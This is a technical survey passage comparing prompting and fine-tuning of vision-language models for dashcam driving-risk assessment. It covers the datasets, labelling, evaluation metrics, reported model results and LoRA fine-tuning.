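# Prompting versus Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Driving Risk Assessment

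## What does it mean for a vision-language model to assess driving risk?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. If it is given a few frames from a dashcam and asked how dangerous the situation is, it can reply with a yes or no, a number, or a paragraph of explanation. These judgements could be used to warn a driver or make an automated vehicle slow down earlier. They could also help insurers and fleet operators, who have far more dashcam footage than their staff can watch.

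The two main ways to get such a judgement are prompting and fine-tuning, and *NuRisk* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods this way. Prompting changes only the model's input, not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The input can be just the frames and a question, or it can also include definitions of the risk levels, a written description of the scene or a few solved examples. Researchers call a test "zero-shot" when the model gets no solved examples and no training on the task.

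Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of one task, such as clips paired with the correct event label. Several of the driving studies train only a small set of added weights, usually with a technique called LoRA, and freeze the rest.

Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so a score is of little use without the model's name and the date of the test.

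### From frames to an answer

Most of the VLMs in these studies combine a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for a widely used open family of models. The vision encoder cuts each frame into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, it compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single "visual token".

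The visual tokens then go into the same sequence as the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the language model in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL receives a patch vector just as it receives the vector for any other token. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the frames, the question and the answer so far.

A vision-language model has to infer how far away the car ahead is, and whether it is getting closer, from the patch features its vision encoder produces. It has no direct measurement of distance or speed, such as the distance in metres that a lidar returns.

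The choice of frames matters too. Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-AutoDrive* that the critical part of a dashcam clip often spans 5 to 15 frames, or about 0.17 to 0.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) give their models five frames, half a second apart, in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*. That spacing suits the slow build-up of danger they study, but a brief impact could fall between two frames and barely show in the input.

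The model gives its risk grade as text. A script has to extract the number or label from the answer before the grade can be compared with a reference, so an answer can fail solely because it is in the wrong format.

### Six tasks under one name

Three datasets come up repeatedly in this work. *DRAMA* (Malla, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains 17,785 two-second clips from Tokyo streets, with a box and a caption for the object that mattered most to the driver. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with camera, radar and lidar recordings and 3D boxes around road users. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) provides 1,500 dashcam clips of about 40 seconds each, half of which contain a collision or near-collision.

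"Risk assessment" on such data can mean quite different things. A single system, *DriveSafe* (2026), outputs a yes or no on risk, a caption, a box around the risky object and a safety suggestion, and each of these needs its own kind of marking. At least six tasks go by the name:

- Saying whether a hazard is present. Godbole, Gao and Tu (2025), in *DRAMA-X*, ask for a yes or no about a single frame. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, ask no question at all. They use CLIP, a model that only computes how similar an image and a phrase are, and subtract the score for a phrase like "normal driving scene" from the score for a hazard phrase. When the difference passes a threshold, the frame counts as hazardous. They compare the flagged stretches of video with intervals that people marked by hand.
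- Locating the hazard. The output is usually a box, and the usual score is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and reference boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. *CoRE* (2026) reports this for DRAMA. A baseline that learned from DRAMA's boxes and captions has a mean IoU of 53.30% there, and 59.30% of its boxes reach an IoU of one half.
- Grading severity. Gao and colleagues grade each road user from 0 (a collision) to 5 (lowest risk). Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Is it safe to cross?*, grade a street crossing from a pedestrian's position, from −2 to 2. On both scales a higher number means less danger, which is easy to misread.
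- Recognising a crash or near-crash. Bhat and colleagues give the model a clip of four to six seconds and three options: normal driving, near-collision or collision. The event, if there is one, is in the clip. Anticipating a crash is harder. In the Nexar challenge the clips stop 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event, and *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) chose the Nexar data because they support anticipation as well as recognition.
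- Inferring a hidden hazard from a precursor. A precursor is a visible sign, such as sudden braking ahead, of a hazard that is not yet in view. Liu and colleagues cut off the model's frames before the hazard appears, and the model has to name the hazard and the sign that points to it. In their 523 scenarios the median time between the precursor and the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds.
- Matching human ratings of danger. People look at a scene and rate how dangerous it seems, and the model's ratings should follow theirs. The target here is an opinion, and whether anything bad went on to happen is a separate matter.

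These tasks can have different correct answers for the same clip. Suppose the ego vehicle (the vehicle from whose position one judges the scene) passes a stopped bus with room to spare, and nothing happens. For crash recognition, the correct answer is "normal driving". For the precursor task, it may be that a child could step out from behind the bus. A person rating the danger might rate it low or high. So a model that does badly on one of these tasks may still do well on another, and a claim that a model "can assess driving risk" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

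### Labels from formulas

To score a model, or to train one, researchers need an answer key. For severity grades they can compute one. The most common ingredient is time-to-collision (TTC), the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For one vehicle following another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where $d$ is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, $v_F$ is the follower's speed and $v_L$ the leader's.

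If the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 5 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. If both cars drive at 15 m/s, the gap stays at 20 m and there is no TTC to compute. A single image could look the same in both cases, with the car ahead at the same size and position. Half a second later, the gap in the first case has shrunk to 15 m and the car ahead looks roughly a third larger. A model therefore needs several frames, or the speeds given as text, to tell the cases apart, and when it fails on a single image, the cause may be missing information in the input.

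Even when the TTC is known, someone has to decide how short a TTC is dangerous. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) reports that existing studies use thresholds from 1 to 3 seconds. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) uses 1.5 seconds, a value taken from a US Federal Highway Administration model. The two-second TTC in the example above counts as a conflict under a 3-second threshold but as safe under a 1.5-second one.

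The TTC formula also misses some risks. It assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, as *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) explains, so it doesn't account for a leader that has just started to brake hard. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) notes that TTC covers only vehicles in the same lane and treats a pair as safe whenever the follower is no faster than the leader, however small the gap. Two cars travelling at 15 m/s with 2 m between them count as safe, though the follower covers 2 m in about 0.13 seconds. Gao and colleagues combine TTC with distance in their grades, which helps with this case.

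Anyone can recompute labels that come from a formula, but the formula needs measured positions and speeds. nuScenes includes these measurements, but ordinary dashcam clips do not, so their labels have to come from people or other models.

### Labels from people and from other models

Hwang and colleagues wrote rules for their five grades. For example, any car coming towards the crosswalk means −2, and a pedestrian signal at "stop" with no car approaching means −1. Three researchers applied the rules to 55 images and took the majority vote. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), was 0.61. This is respectable, but the three still disagreed fairly often despite using the same written rules and pictures. A model's score against such labels is therefore limited to somewhere below 100%, and 55 images are too few to show exactly where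 the limit is.

Malla and colleagues built DRAMA from the moments in 91 hours of driving when the driver braked in response to something outside the car. Annotators then said whether each clip was risky, drew a box around the important object and explained its role. They labelled 95.95% of the clips risky, so the selection of clips largely determined the labels. In 8.5% of cases the important object was infrastructure, which includes red traffic lights. "Risky" in DRAMA thus means something close to "the driver had a reason to brake", which is a much weaker condition than being near a crash.

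Moura and colleagues define the classes in the Nexar dataset by outcome. A collision is an accident between the ego vehicle and a third party, a near-collision is a close call between them, and everything else is normal driving. Ten annotators marked when each event happened and when a focused person could first have recognised the danger. The dataset uses the median of the ten times for the event itself. It uses the second-latest time for when the danger became recognisable, because opinions on that varied a lot. The public clips include only events with cars and trucks, and only impacts on the front of the ego vehicle, so a score on Nexar doesn't measure how well a model assesses risks involving pedestrians or cyclists.

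Bhat and colleagues also used Nexar footage, but from a separate collection of about 10,000 videos, so "Nexar" scores in different papers may not be based on the same clips.

Models increasingly help write the reference answers used to test VLMs. For each of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, two experts agreed on a short summary of the precursor and the hazard. Three VLMs (Doubao, Qwen-VL and GPT-4o) then drafted, checked and merged the detailed annotations. Experts audited a tenth of these annotations and sent back 3.8% of that sample. In the experiments, Qwen-VL-max marked the responses. Qwen models also helped write the reference answers and were among those tested, which might favour them, although the study tested four InternVL models in the same way. In DRAMA-X, tracking software worked out how each pedestrian and cyclist was moving, and Qwen2.5-VL turned that into sentences. Godbole and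 colleagues warn that this automatic process may introduce errors in crowded scenes.

### How researchers score the answers

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the label. It is easy to understand and, when one class is rare or very common, easy to misuse. For a yes-or-no task it helps to count true positives (TP, hazards that the model flagged), false positives (FP, false alarms) and false negatives (FN, hazards that it missed). Then

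$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of hazards it caught. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. With more than two classes, researchers compute these scores for each class.

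The test by Bhat and colleagues shows why metrics other than accuracy are necessary. They used 198 clips, 66 from each of three classes. Before any further training, Cosmos-Reason1 7B, a 2025 model from NVIDIA, classified nearly every clip as "normal driving". Its accuracy was 35.35%, compared with 33.3% for a rule that always gives that answer, and its F1 for collisions was 0.

F1 can mislead too. In DRAMA-X, 97% of the scenes are labeled "risky", so a model that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 97% and an F1 of about 98.5% with no skill. Godbole and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of risky and safe scenes that a model classifies correctly. Always answering "yes" would score 50%. Of the five models they questioned directly, GPT-4o had by far the lowest F1 (28.54%) and the highest balanced accuracy (57.00%). These figures imply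 that it flagged only about one in six risky scenes but cleared about 97% of the safe ones. Whether that makes it the best or the worst of the five depends on how serious a missed hazard is, which neither metric measures.

Grades on a scale need measures other than accuracy, because accuracy treats a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 0 in place of a 5. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and true grades, so it counts the 0 as a larger mistake. When all grades are whole numbers, every wrong answer is off by at least 1, so MAE can't be lower than 1 minus the accuracy, and readers can use this limit to check published tables.

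Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) gives it as

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad W_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of cases with true grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the model predicted each grade as often as it did, but independently of the true grade. It equals the number of cases with true grade $i$ times the number with predicted grade $j$, divided by the total number of cases. A QWK of 1 is full agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

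Take six cases.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every prediction is off by one, so accuracy is 0 and MAE is 1. The numerator of the fraction in QWK is the sum of the squared errors, 6. The denominator comes from pairing each of the six true grades with each of the six predicted grades, adding up the 36 squared differences to get 186, and dividing by 6 to get 31. QWK is therefore 1 − 6/31, or about 0.81. Agreement looks strong despite the zero accuracy because the model puts the cases in nearly the correct order. Gao and colleagues report a similar gap for one prompted model, with an accuracy of 0.33 and a QWK of 0.89.

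QWK also depends on how widely the true grades spread. If the true grades are 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and the predictions are 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, accuracy is again 0 and MAE is again 1, but the bottom of the fraction shrinks to 3 and QWK drops to −1. In ordinary traffic most road users pose little risk, so the true grades bunch at one end and one-step errors can lower QWK sharply. A model that gives every case the same grade gets exactly 0 when the true grades vary, however close its guesses are. If the labels and predictions are all the same grade, the bottom of the fraction is zero and QWK is undefined, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) warns that the value of a weighted kappa is hard to interpret in general. QWK is safest to read alongside accuracy and MAE.

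A few other measures are less common. Hwang and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation alongside accuracy; it uses only the order of the grades. Average precision suits models that output a confidence between 0 and 1, because it summarises precision over all possible alarm thresholds. The Nexar challenge averages it over the three times before the event. For free text, some studies have another model mark the answer against a rubric. Others compute BERTScore, which measures similarity in wording and meaning, though it barely separates the five models in DRAMA-X, which all scored between 80% and 83% on their suggested actions.

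### Why scores from different tasks do not compare

An accuracy of 60% would be far above chance on Bhat and colleagues' three equal classes, modest on a yes-or-no test with equal classes, and well below what a model would score on DRAMA-X by always answering "yes". Papers should report chance accuracy next to each score more often, but this would only partly make the scores comparable, because the labels also mean different things. A grade based on TTC depends on a threshold, a DRAMA label on whether the driver braked, and a precursor label on what two experts thought a reasonable observer could infer.

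The problem persists even between datasets for what looks like one task. *BADAS* (2025) sorted the crashes in the major collision-prediction datasets by whether the ego vehicle was involved. It always was in Nexar, but older datasets such as DAD also contain crashes between other vehicles that the dashcam recorded. A model that raises an alarm when two other cars collide ahead would be right by DAD's labels but wrong by Nexar's definitions.

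## How does prompting get a risk judgement from a model without training it?

A prompted model has only its input and what it learned in its original training to go on, so the prompt has to contain the whole task. Here is a complete short example, for a model that receives five frames and a record of one road user:

```
You are an expert in traffic safety. Grade the risk that the ego vehicle
hits the road user in the record. Use only the frames and the record.
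Do not make up missing values.
```

A prompt can include a risk scale for the model to apply without training. For example, the scale can use time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Risk is high (3) if TTC is below 1.5 s, or if the gap is below 3 m at an ego speed above 5 m/s. It is medium (2) if TTC is from 1.5 s to 3 s, and low (1) if TTC is above 3 s or the gap is not closing. If two levels fit, the prompt instructs the model to choose the higher one.

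Solved example
Record: cyclist, same lane, gap 12 m, ego 10 m/s, cyclist 4 m/s
Answer: {"reason": "Gap closes at 6 m/s, so TTC is 2 s", "risk": 2}

Scene to grade
[five frames, 0.5 s apart]
Record: car, same lane, gap 14 m, ego 15 m/s, car 5 m/s

Work out the closing speed and the TTC before you choose a level.
Reply only with JSON in the format of the example.
```

The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the TTC is 1.4 seconds and the correct level is 3. A short script could do this arithmetic without a model. A VLM is useful for what the record leaves out, such as a child at the kerb. Explicit thresholds make the answers easy to check, but a scale that mentions only TTC and distance gives the model no way to take the child into account.

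### What each part contributes

The first sentence of the prompt gives the model a role. Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance*, also tell the model it is an expert in urban traffic risk. They used the same prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether the role helps. A role has a clearer purpose when it sets the viewpoint, because the same scene can be safe for a driver and dangerous for someone about to step off the kerb.

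The scene record supplies measurements that the model would otherwise have to estimate from pixels. In the test by Carvalho and colleagues, each record has one entry per second for seven seconds. It lists readings from the car, the detected objects with their distance and lane position, and some context. The researchers instruct the model to use only this information and not to invent missing data. A model given only the record can't detect errors in it.

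The risk scale defines what the numbers mean for the model. Researchers also write such scales for human annotators, and some leave more to judgement than others. *Drive-P2D* (2026) defines its levels from 1 to 5 by how likely a collision is in the short term and how bad it would be, and averages two annotators' grades. *Safety4DM* (2026) bases its levels from 0 to 3 on a physical quantity that marks when the road becomes hard to pass, chosen separately for floodwater, snow and obstacles. A scale based on physical quantities leaves less room for disagreement, but it needs a suitable quantity for every hazard.

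Solved examples in the prompt allow in-context learning, in which the model imitates them. An example can convey something that is hard to put into a rule, such as how close a parked van has to be before it matters. But it can also mislead the model. The only solved case in the prompt above has level 2, and a model may lean towards that answer just because the example has it.

Some prompts called "few-shot" give the model written definitions of the labels instead of solved examples. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models*, Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to label 200 dashcam images for traffic density, visibility at intersections and stop signs. Their "zero-shot" prompt only named the labels, their "few-shot" prompt described when one or two of them apply, and their "multi-shot" prompt described all of them. For visibility, which had three possible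 labels, agreement with two human raters rose from 21.7% with the zero-shot prompt to 34.6% with the few-shot prompt and 57.0% with the multi-shot prompt. For traffic density, it rose from 53.5% to 67.6% with the few-shot prompt, and the multi-shot prompt brought no further gain (67.1%).

The 57.0% is better than it looks because the two raters agreed with each other on visibility for only 56.5% of the 200 images. However, Yoshihara and colleagues used these images mainly to develop their prompts, so agreement on new images might be lower. Even with every label defined, GPT-4o identified none of the scenes that the raters had put in the highest traffic category.

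The request to work out the TTC first is chain-of-thought prompting. It can help because each token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written down a closing speed, it can use it in the next step. This is also why the example's JSON (a text format that programs can read) puts "reason" before "risk". If "risk" came first, the model would pick a level and could only justify it afterwards. Many newer models reason before they write any visible answer, so the order probably matters less for them.

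A fixed output format lets a script collect thousands of answers. Carvalho and colleagues allowed only JSON with numeric codes, including a severity code from 0 to 6. This made the answers comparable, but on 16 scenes with pedestrians close to the car, three models still differed in how severe they rated the risk, how often they gave high grades, which evidence they cited and the cause they gave. Two of the models, GPT 4-Mini and DeepSeek-Chat, received the same text-only input, while the third also received images.

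The scale may have contributed to the disagreement. Its levels ("low", "moderate", "elevated") have no stated boundaries. As printed, the codes also equate "risk identified" with severity level 1, which is labelled "safe mode" on the severity scale. The study compares the models with each other and not with an answer key, so it can't show which was right.

### An early case: GPT-4V at street crossings

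Hwang and colleagues tested most of these parts in 2024 with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They wanted a robot to help blind people cross the street. A four-legged robot photographed crossings from several angles while one of the researchers drove a car to stage unsafe scenes. The correct grades for the 55 images, from −2 (totally unsafe) to 2 (totally safe), came from the written rules described earlier.

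The basic prompt explained which view each part of the image showed, listed the criteria for the five grades and asked for a score with a reason. The other versions added either chain-of-thought steps or markings drawn on the images by separate vision software.

| Version | Correct grades (of 55) | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 14 | 25% | 0.36 |
| With chain-of-thought steps | 9 | 16% | 0.25 |
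| With boxes around objects | 18 | 33% | 0.12 |
| With masks over objects | 25 | 45% | 0.28 |
| With arrows for average movement | 25 | 45% | 0.43 |

Random guessing among the five grades would be right 20% of the time, so the basic prompt was barely better than chance and the chain-of-thought version was worse than chance. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning steps made GPT-4V wordy and oversensitive to keywords. For instance, it would mention a distant car and then rate crossing as unsafe.

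A simpler possible cause is that the printed steps end with a score from 1 to 5, while the criteria run from −2 to 2. A model that followed the steps would give the most dangerous crossing a 1, which means "partially safe" under the criteria. The drop is also only five images, and the model's randomness setting (its "temperature") was 1, so chance could account for much of it. This experiment is therefore weak evidence against chain-of-thought prompting in general.

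The gain from the masks is also doubtful. With the masks, GPT-4V rated more scenes unsafe, and because most of the labels were on the unsafe side, accuracy rose even though the correlation fell. Only the movement arrows improved both measures, which makes sense for a model that otherwise receives only still images.

GPT-4V's written reasons help to locate its errors. In one scene, it wrote that no car was approaching the crosswalk directly. When the image included an arrow, it wrote that a vehicle was moving towards the crosswalk. Both explanations sound equally plausible, so a user who couldn't see the street couldn't have known that the first was wrong.

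### Repeating and rewording the question

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can shift them further. One remedy is to ask many times and take the average or the most common answer, a technique known as self-consistency. Suppose each answer has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two answers have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ answers then has an error variance of

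$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging 100 answers cuts the variance to a hundredth. If $\rho = 0.5$, the variance can't fall below half, no matter how many answers are averaged, because averaging removes only the random part of the error. Rewording the question can reduce $\rho$, since different wordings may cause different errors.

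Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, applied this idea to perceived risk. They used 210 photographs taken from a moving car on German roads. For an earlier study, de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, 1,378 people had each rated 100 of these images from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), which gave about 650 ratings per image. The measure of success was the correlation $r$ between GPT-4V's average score for an image and the average human score. Driessen and colleagues had three hypotheses, and the results supported all of them:

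1. *Repeating the same question improves the match.* They showed GPT-4V four images at a time, in random combinations, until it had seen each image at least 175 times. The correlation rose with the number of repetitions and then began to level off, as the formula predicts. In a separate run with about 19 ratings per image, the direct question about risk reached 0.70.
2. *Combining different questions improves it further.* They asked 24 questions about things like stress, difficulty, comfort and the chance of a collision. A single score that captured what the answers had in common correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings.
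3. *Object detections add something that GPT-4V misses.* They combined this score with the number of people in the image, the average size of the boxes around detected objects and the car's speed. The correlation rose to 0.83, compared with 0.75 for those three measurements without GPT-4V.

The correlation with the risk ratings depended heavily on the question. Asking how confident a driver would feel gave −0.76 (negative because confidence falls as risk rises), and asking about stress gave 0.73, but traffic density gave only 0.42 and risk to pedestrians 0.13. Answers about a driver's feelings matched the ratings better than answers to most questions about what was on the road, perhaps because the ratings are themselves impressions.

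The second hypothesis has weaker support than the first. The combined score drew on about 440 ratings per image, far more than any single question received, yet the confidence question alone came within 0.02 of it with only about 18. Driessen and colleagues acknowledge that one well-chosen question, repeated often enough, might do as well as all 24.

GPT-4V had to see several images together to rank them by risk. When it saw one image at a time, it answered "20" on a 100-point scale in 73.7% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.38 even after 211 repetitions per image. A dashcam system has only the current scene, so it would need reference images in the prompt to get the same benefit. The study did not test this.

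In the data record for the human ratings, de Winter reports that a single participant's ratings correlated on average at 0.41 with the population's. GPT-4V's pooled score did much better at 0.78, although it had the advantage of averaging hundreds of answers. The human ratings also measure perceived danger. People weren't told the speed, but they gave lower ratings to images taken at higher speed ($r = -0.63$), probably because drivers go fast on empty roads. A crash at high speed is still worse, and a model that matches these ratings well would not necessarily take that into account.

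The long run with the direct risk question cost $287, or about $1.37 per image for one averaged score. Averaging also can't help when a model repeats the same mistake. Yoshihara and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at a low temperature, and GPT-4o gave the same visibility label all ten times for 164 of the 200 images, but some of those labels were wrong.

### A small model on accident videos

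The tests so far used still images and human judgements, whereas *Reading Risk* (Avena, Couto and Costa, 2026) used accident videos and a much smaller model, MobileCLIP-S2. This model only compares images with phrases, like the CLIP model that Greer and colleagues used, so the "prompt" is a list of phrases. Each describes a dashcam view of safe driving, a low-risk situation or an accident.

For each frame, the model computes a similarity $s_i$ with every phrase $i$. A softmax turns these into shares that add up to 1, and the shares of the accident phrases (the set $A$) add up to the risk score:

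$$P_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{i \in A} \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the best-matching phrases outweigh the others. Avena and colleagues also tried three ways of smoothing over time, because single frames can be blurred or full of glare. The method with the highest average precision blends each frame's vector with a running average of the earlier frames' vectors.

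They tested this on the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), whose test set has 165 five-second clips that end in an accident and 301 that don't. The table compares two of their versions with the trained systems they cite.

| System | Training on accident clips | Average precision | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP, single frames | none | 48.6% | 2.40 s |
| MobileCLIP, running average | none | 50.9% | 2.31 s |
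| DSA (2016) | yes | 48.1% | 1.34 s |
| AdaLEA (2018) | yes | 52.3% | 3.43 s |
| DSTA (2022) | yes | 56.1% | 3.66 s |
| RARE (2025) | yes | 62.2% | 2.51 s |

The other two smoothing methods scored just under 50%, with mean warning times of about 2.5 seconds. Random scores would have an average precision of about 35%, the share of accident clips in the test set. The running average therefore closes a little over half of the gap between chance and RARE. That is a lot for a small model that has never trained on a crash video, but it is still a weak warning system. Avena and colleagues used only the test clips, so any tuning of the phrases or the smoothing on those clips would have raised the scores.

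Newer trained systems do much better. CAMERA, the model in *Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (2025), reaches 77.8% on DAD with a mean warning time of 4.18 seconds. Avena and colleagues argue that systems score above 70% by choosing the version with the best precision, even though it warns later, but CAMERA's early warnings don't fit that explanation. Its warning time is still suspicious. The crash in a DAD clip comes about 4.5 seconds in, so an average lead of 4.18 seconds means the alarm goes off almost as soon as the clip starts. This may reflect a low alarm threshold more than an ability to predict crashes.

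### Later tests with stronger models

General-purpose models have improved greatly since GPT-4V, and some comparisons favour the larger ones. In *Dashcam-Based Collision Anticipation (DCA) Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Merakanapalli (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 1,960 dashcam clips. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, and the three commercial models beat the open models and two zero-shot baselines, one of which was a larger relative of MobileCLIP.

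Prompted models do worse when they have to decide, moment by moment, whether to warn the driver. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) compared a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, with trained systems on clips from four datasets, including DAD and Nexar. They report AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous moment gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Gemini scored 0.568 and the trained systems scored from 0.566 to 0.689, so the task was hard for all of them.

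The gap was far wider on 221 clips in which a driver took over from an assistance system. Gemini warned in the ten seconds before the takeover in only 3.6% of these clips, compared with 94.1% for the best trained system, and its F1 was 0.013 against 0.686. In simulated crashes filmed from the roadside, Gemini warned in 2.1% of clips. That test has no safe clips, so a system that always warned would have got a perfect score.

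Larger models made the opposite mistake, warning too early or when there was no danger. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models short, overlapping pieces of video and asked after each one whether to warn. A warning counted as correctly timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident. On the driving clips, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly only 6.2% of the time and raised at least one false alarm in 81.9% of the safe clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its first warning too early in 90% of the dangerous driving clips. In home and surveillance videos, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 timed 56.2% of its first warnings correctly and raised false alarms in 22.7% of the safe clips.

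Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks too much like the moments before a crash, whereas a fire or a fall at home stands out. The labels may also contribute, because when annotators were unsure which frame first showed the danger, they chose the later one, which makes more warnings count as too early. This can't explain the false alarms in safe clips. All 13 models received the same prompt, so one with stricter thresholds might reduce those false alarms. Newer versions of both models have also come out since.

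Speed and cost are also obstacles. In May 2026, the fastest of the 13 models took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer, while the test required a new decision every 0.3 seconds. Zhao and colleagues estimate that monitoring one camera continuously with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day.

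## How is a model fine-tuned to judge driving risk?

To fine-tune a model for risk assessment, researchers need hundreds or thousands of scenes, each paired with the answer the model should give. They have to write these examples, choose which weights to change and decide when to stop training.

### Turning driving clips into training examples

A training example usually consists of one or more images, a question and a reference answer. In *INSIGHT*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), every question is about which area of the scene needs more attention, and every answer is the same sentence with different pixel coordinates. In *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, Wang and Zhou (2025) trained a system called LKAlert to warn drivers when their car's lane-keeping assistant is about to fail. Its reference answers start with "Yes" or "No", and people also wrote reasons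 for the failures, such as a sharp curve ahead.

Writing answers by hand is slow, so larger projects convert existing labels. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, merges 24 public driving datasets, including DRAMA. One model rewrote the questions and answers into a common format, and another checked each new answer against the original label. Of 5.53 million examples, 3.09 million passed. This check catches mistakes made in rewriting, but not errors in the original labels.

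If the model should also learn to give reasons, a stronger model often writes the examples. In *ReasonDrive*, Chahe used GPT-4o to write them and compared training on reasoning with training on answers alone. For Qwen-Drive, a program identified the car's next manoeuvre from its recorded path, and Qwen3.7-Plus then explained it. A model that knows the outcome can easily give a reason that nobody could have known at the time, so the team used other models to reject explanations that revealed the future. The accepted explanations were still written to fit a known answer, and the driver may have acted for a different reason.

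### What the training rewards

For each token of the reference answer, the model predicts a probability, given the input and the earlier tokens of that answer. The standard loss, which Qwen-Drive uses for text, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reference answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The training software calculates how each trainable weight affects the loss and moves it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

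This loss doesn't fit risk assessment very well. Every token counts equally, so when an LKAlert answer includes a reason, most of the loss comes from the explanation rather than the one-word decision on whether to warn. Like accuracy, the loss ignores the order of risk grades. When the correct grade is 5, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on 4 or on 0. And if nearly all the training clips are safe, the model can get a low loss by always answering "safe".

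### LoRA, adapter layers and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. This takes a lot of memory, because the usual training method, Adam, stores two running averages for each weight that it trains. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

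A matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns has 12,845,056 weights. At rank 64, $A$ and $B$ have 3,584 × 64 = 229,376 values each, for a total of 458,752, or about 3.6% of the full matrix. At rank 8, the total is 57,344, or about 0.45%.

Because its rank is low, the correction can't be just any matrix. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column, so the correction measures one feature of the input and adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to it. Rank 64 allows 64 such features, which may be enough when the model already recognises a pedestrian at the kerb and only has to link that to a risk grade, but may be too few when it has to learn to recognise something new.

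Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the model is initially unchanged. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the update to each depends on the other.

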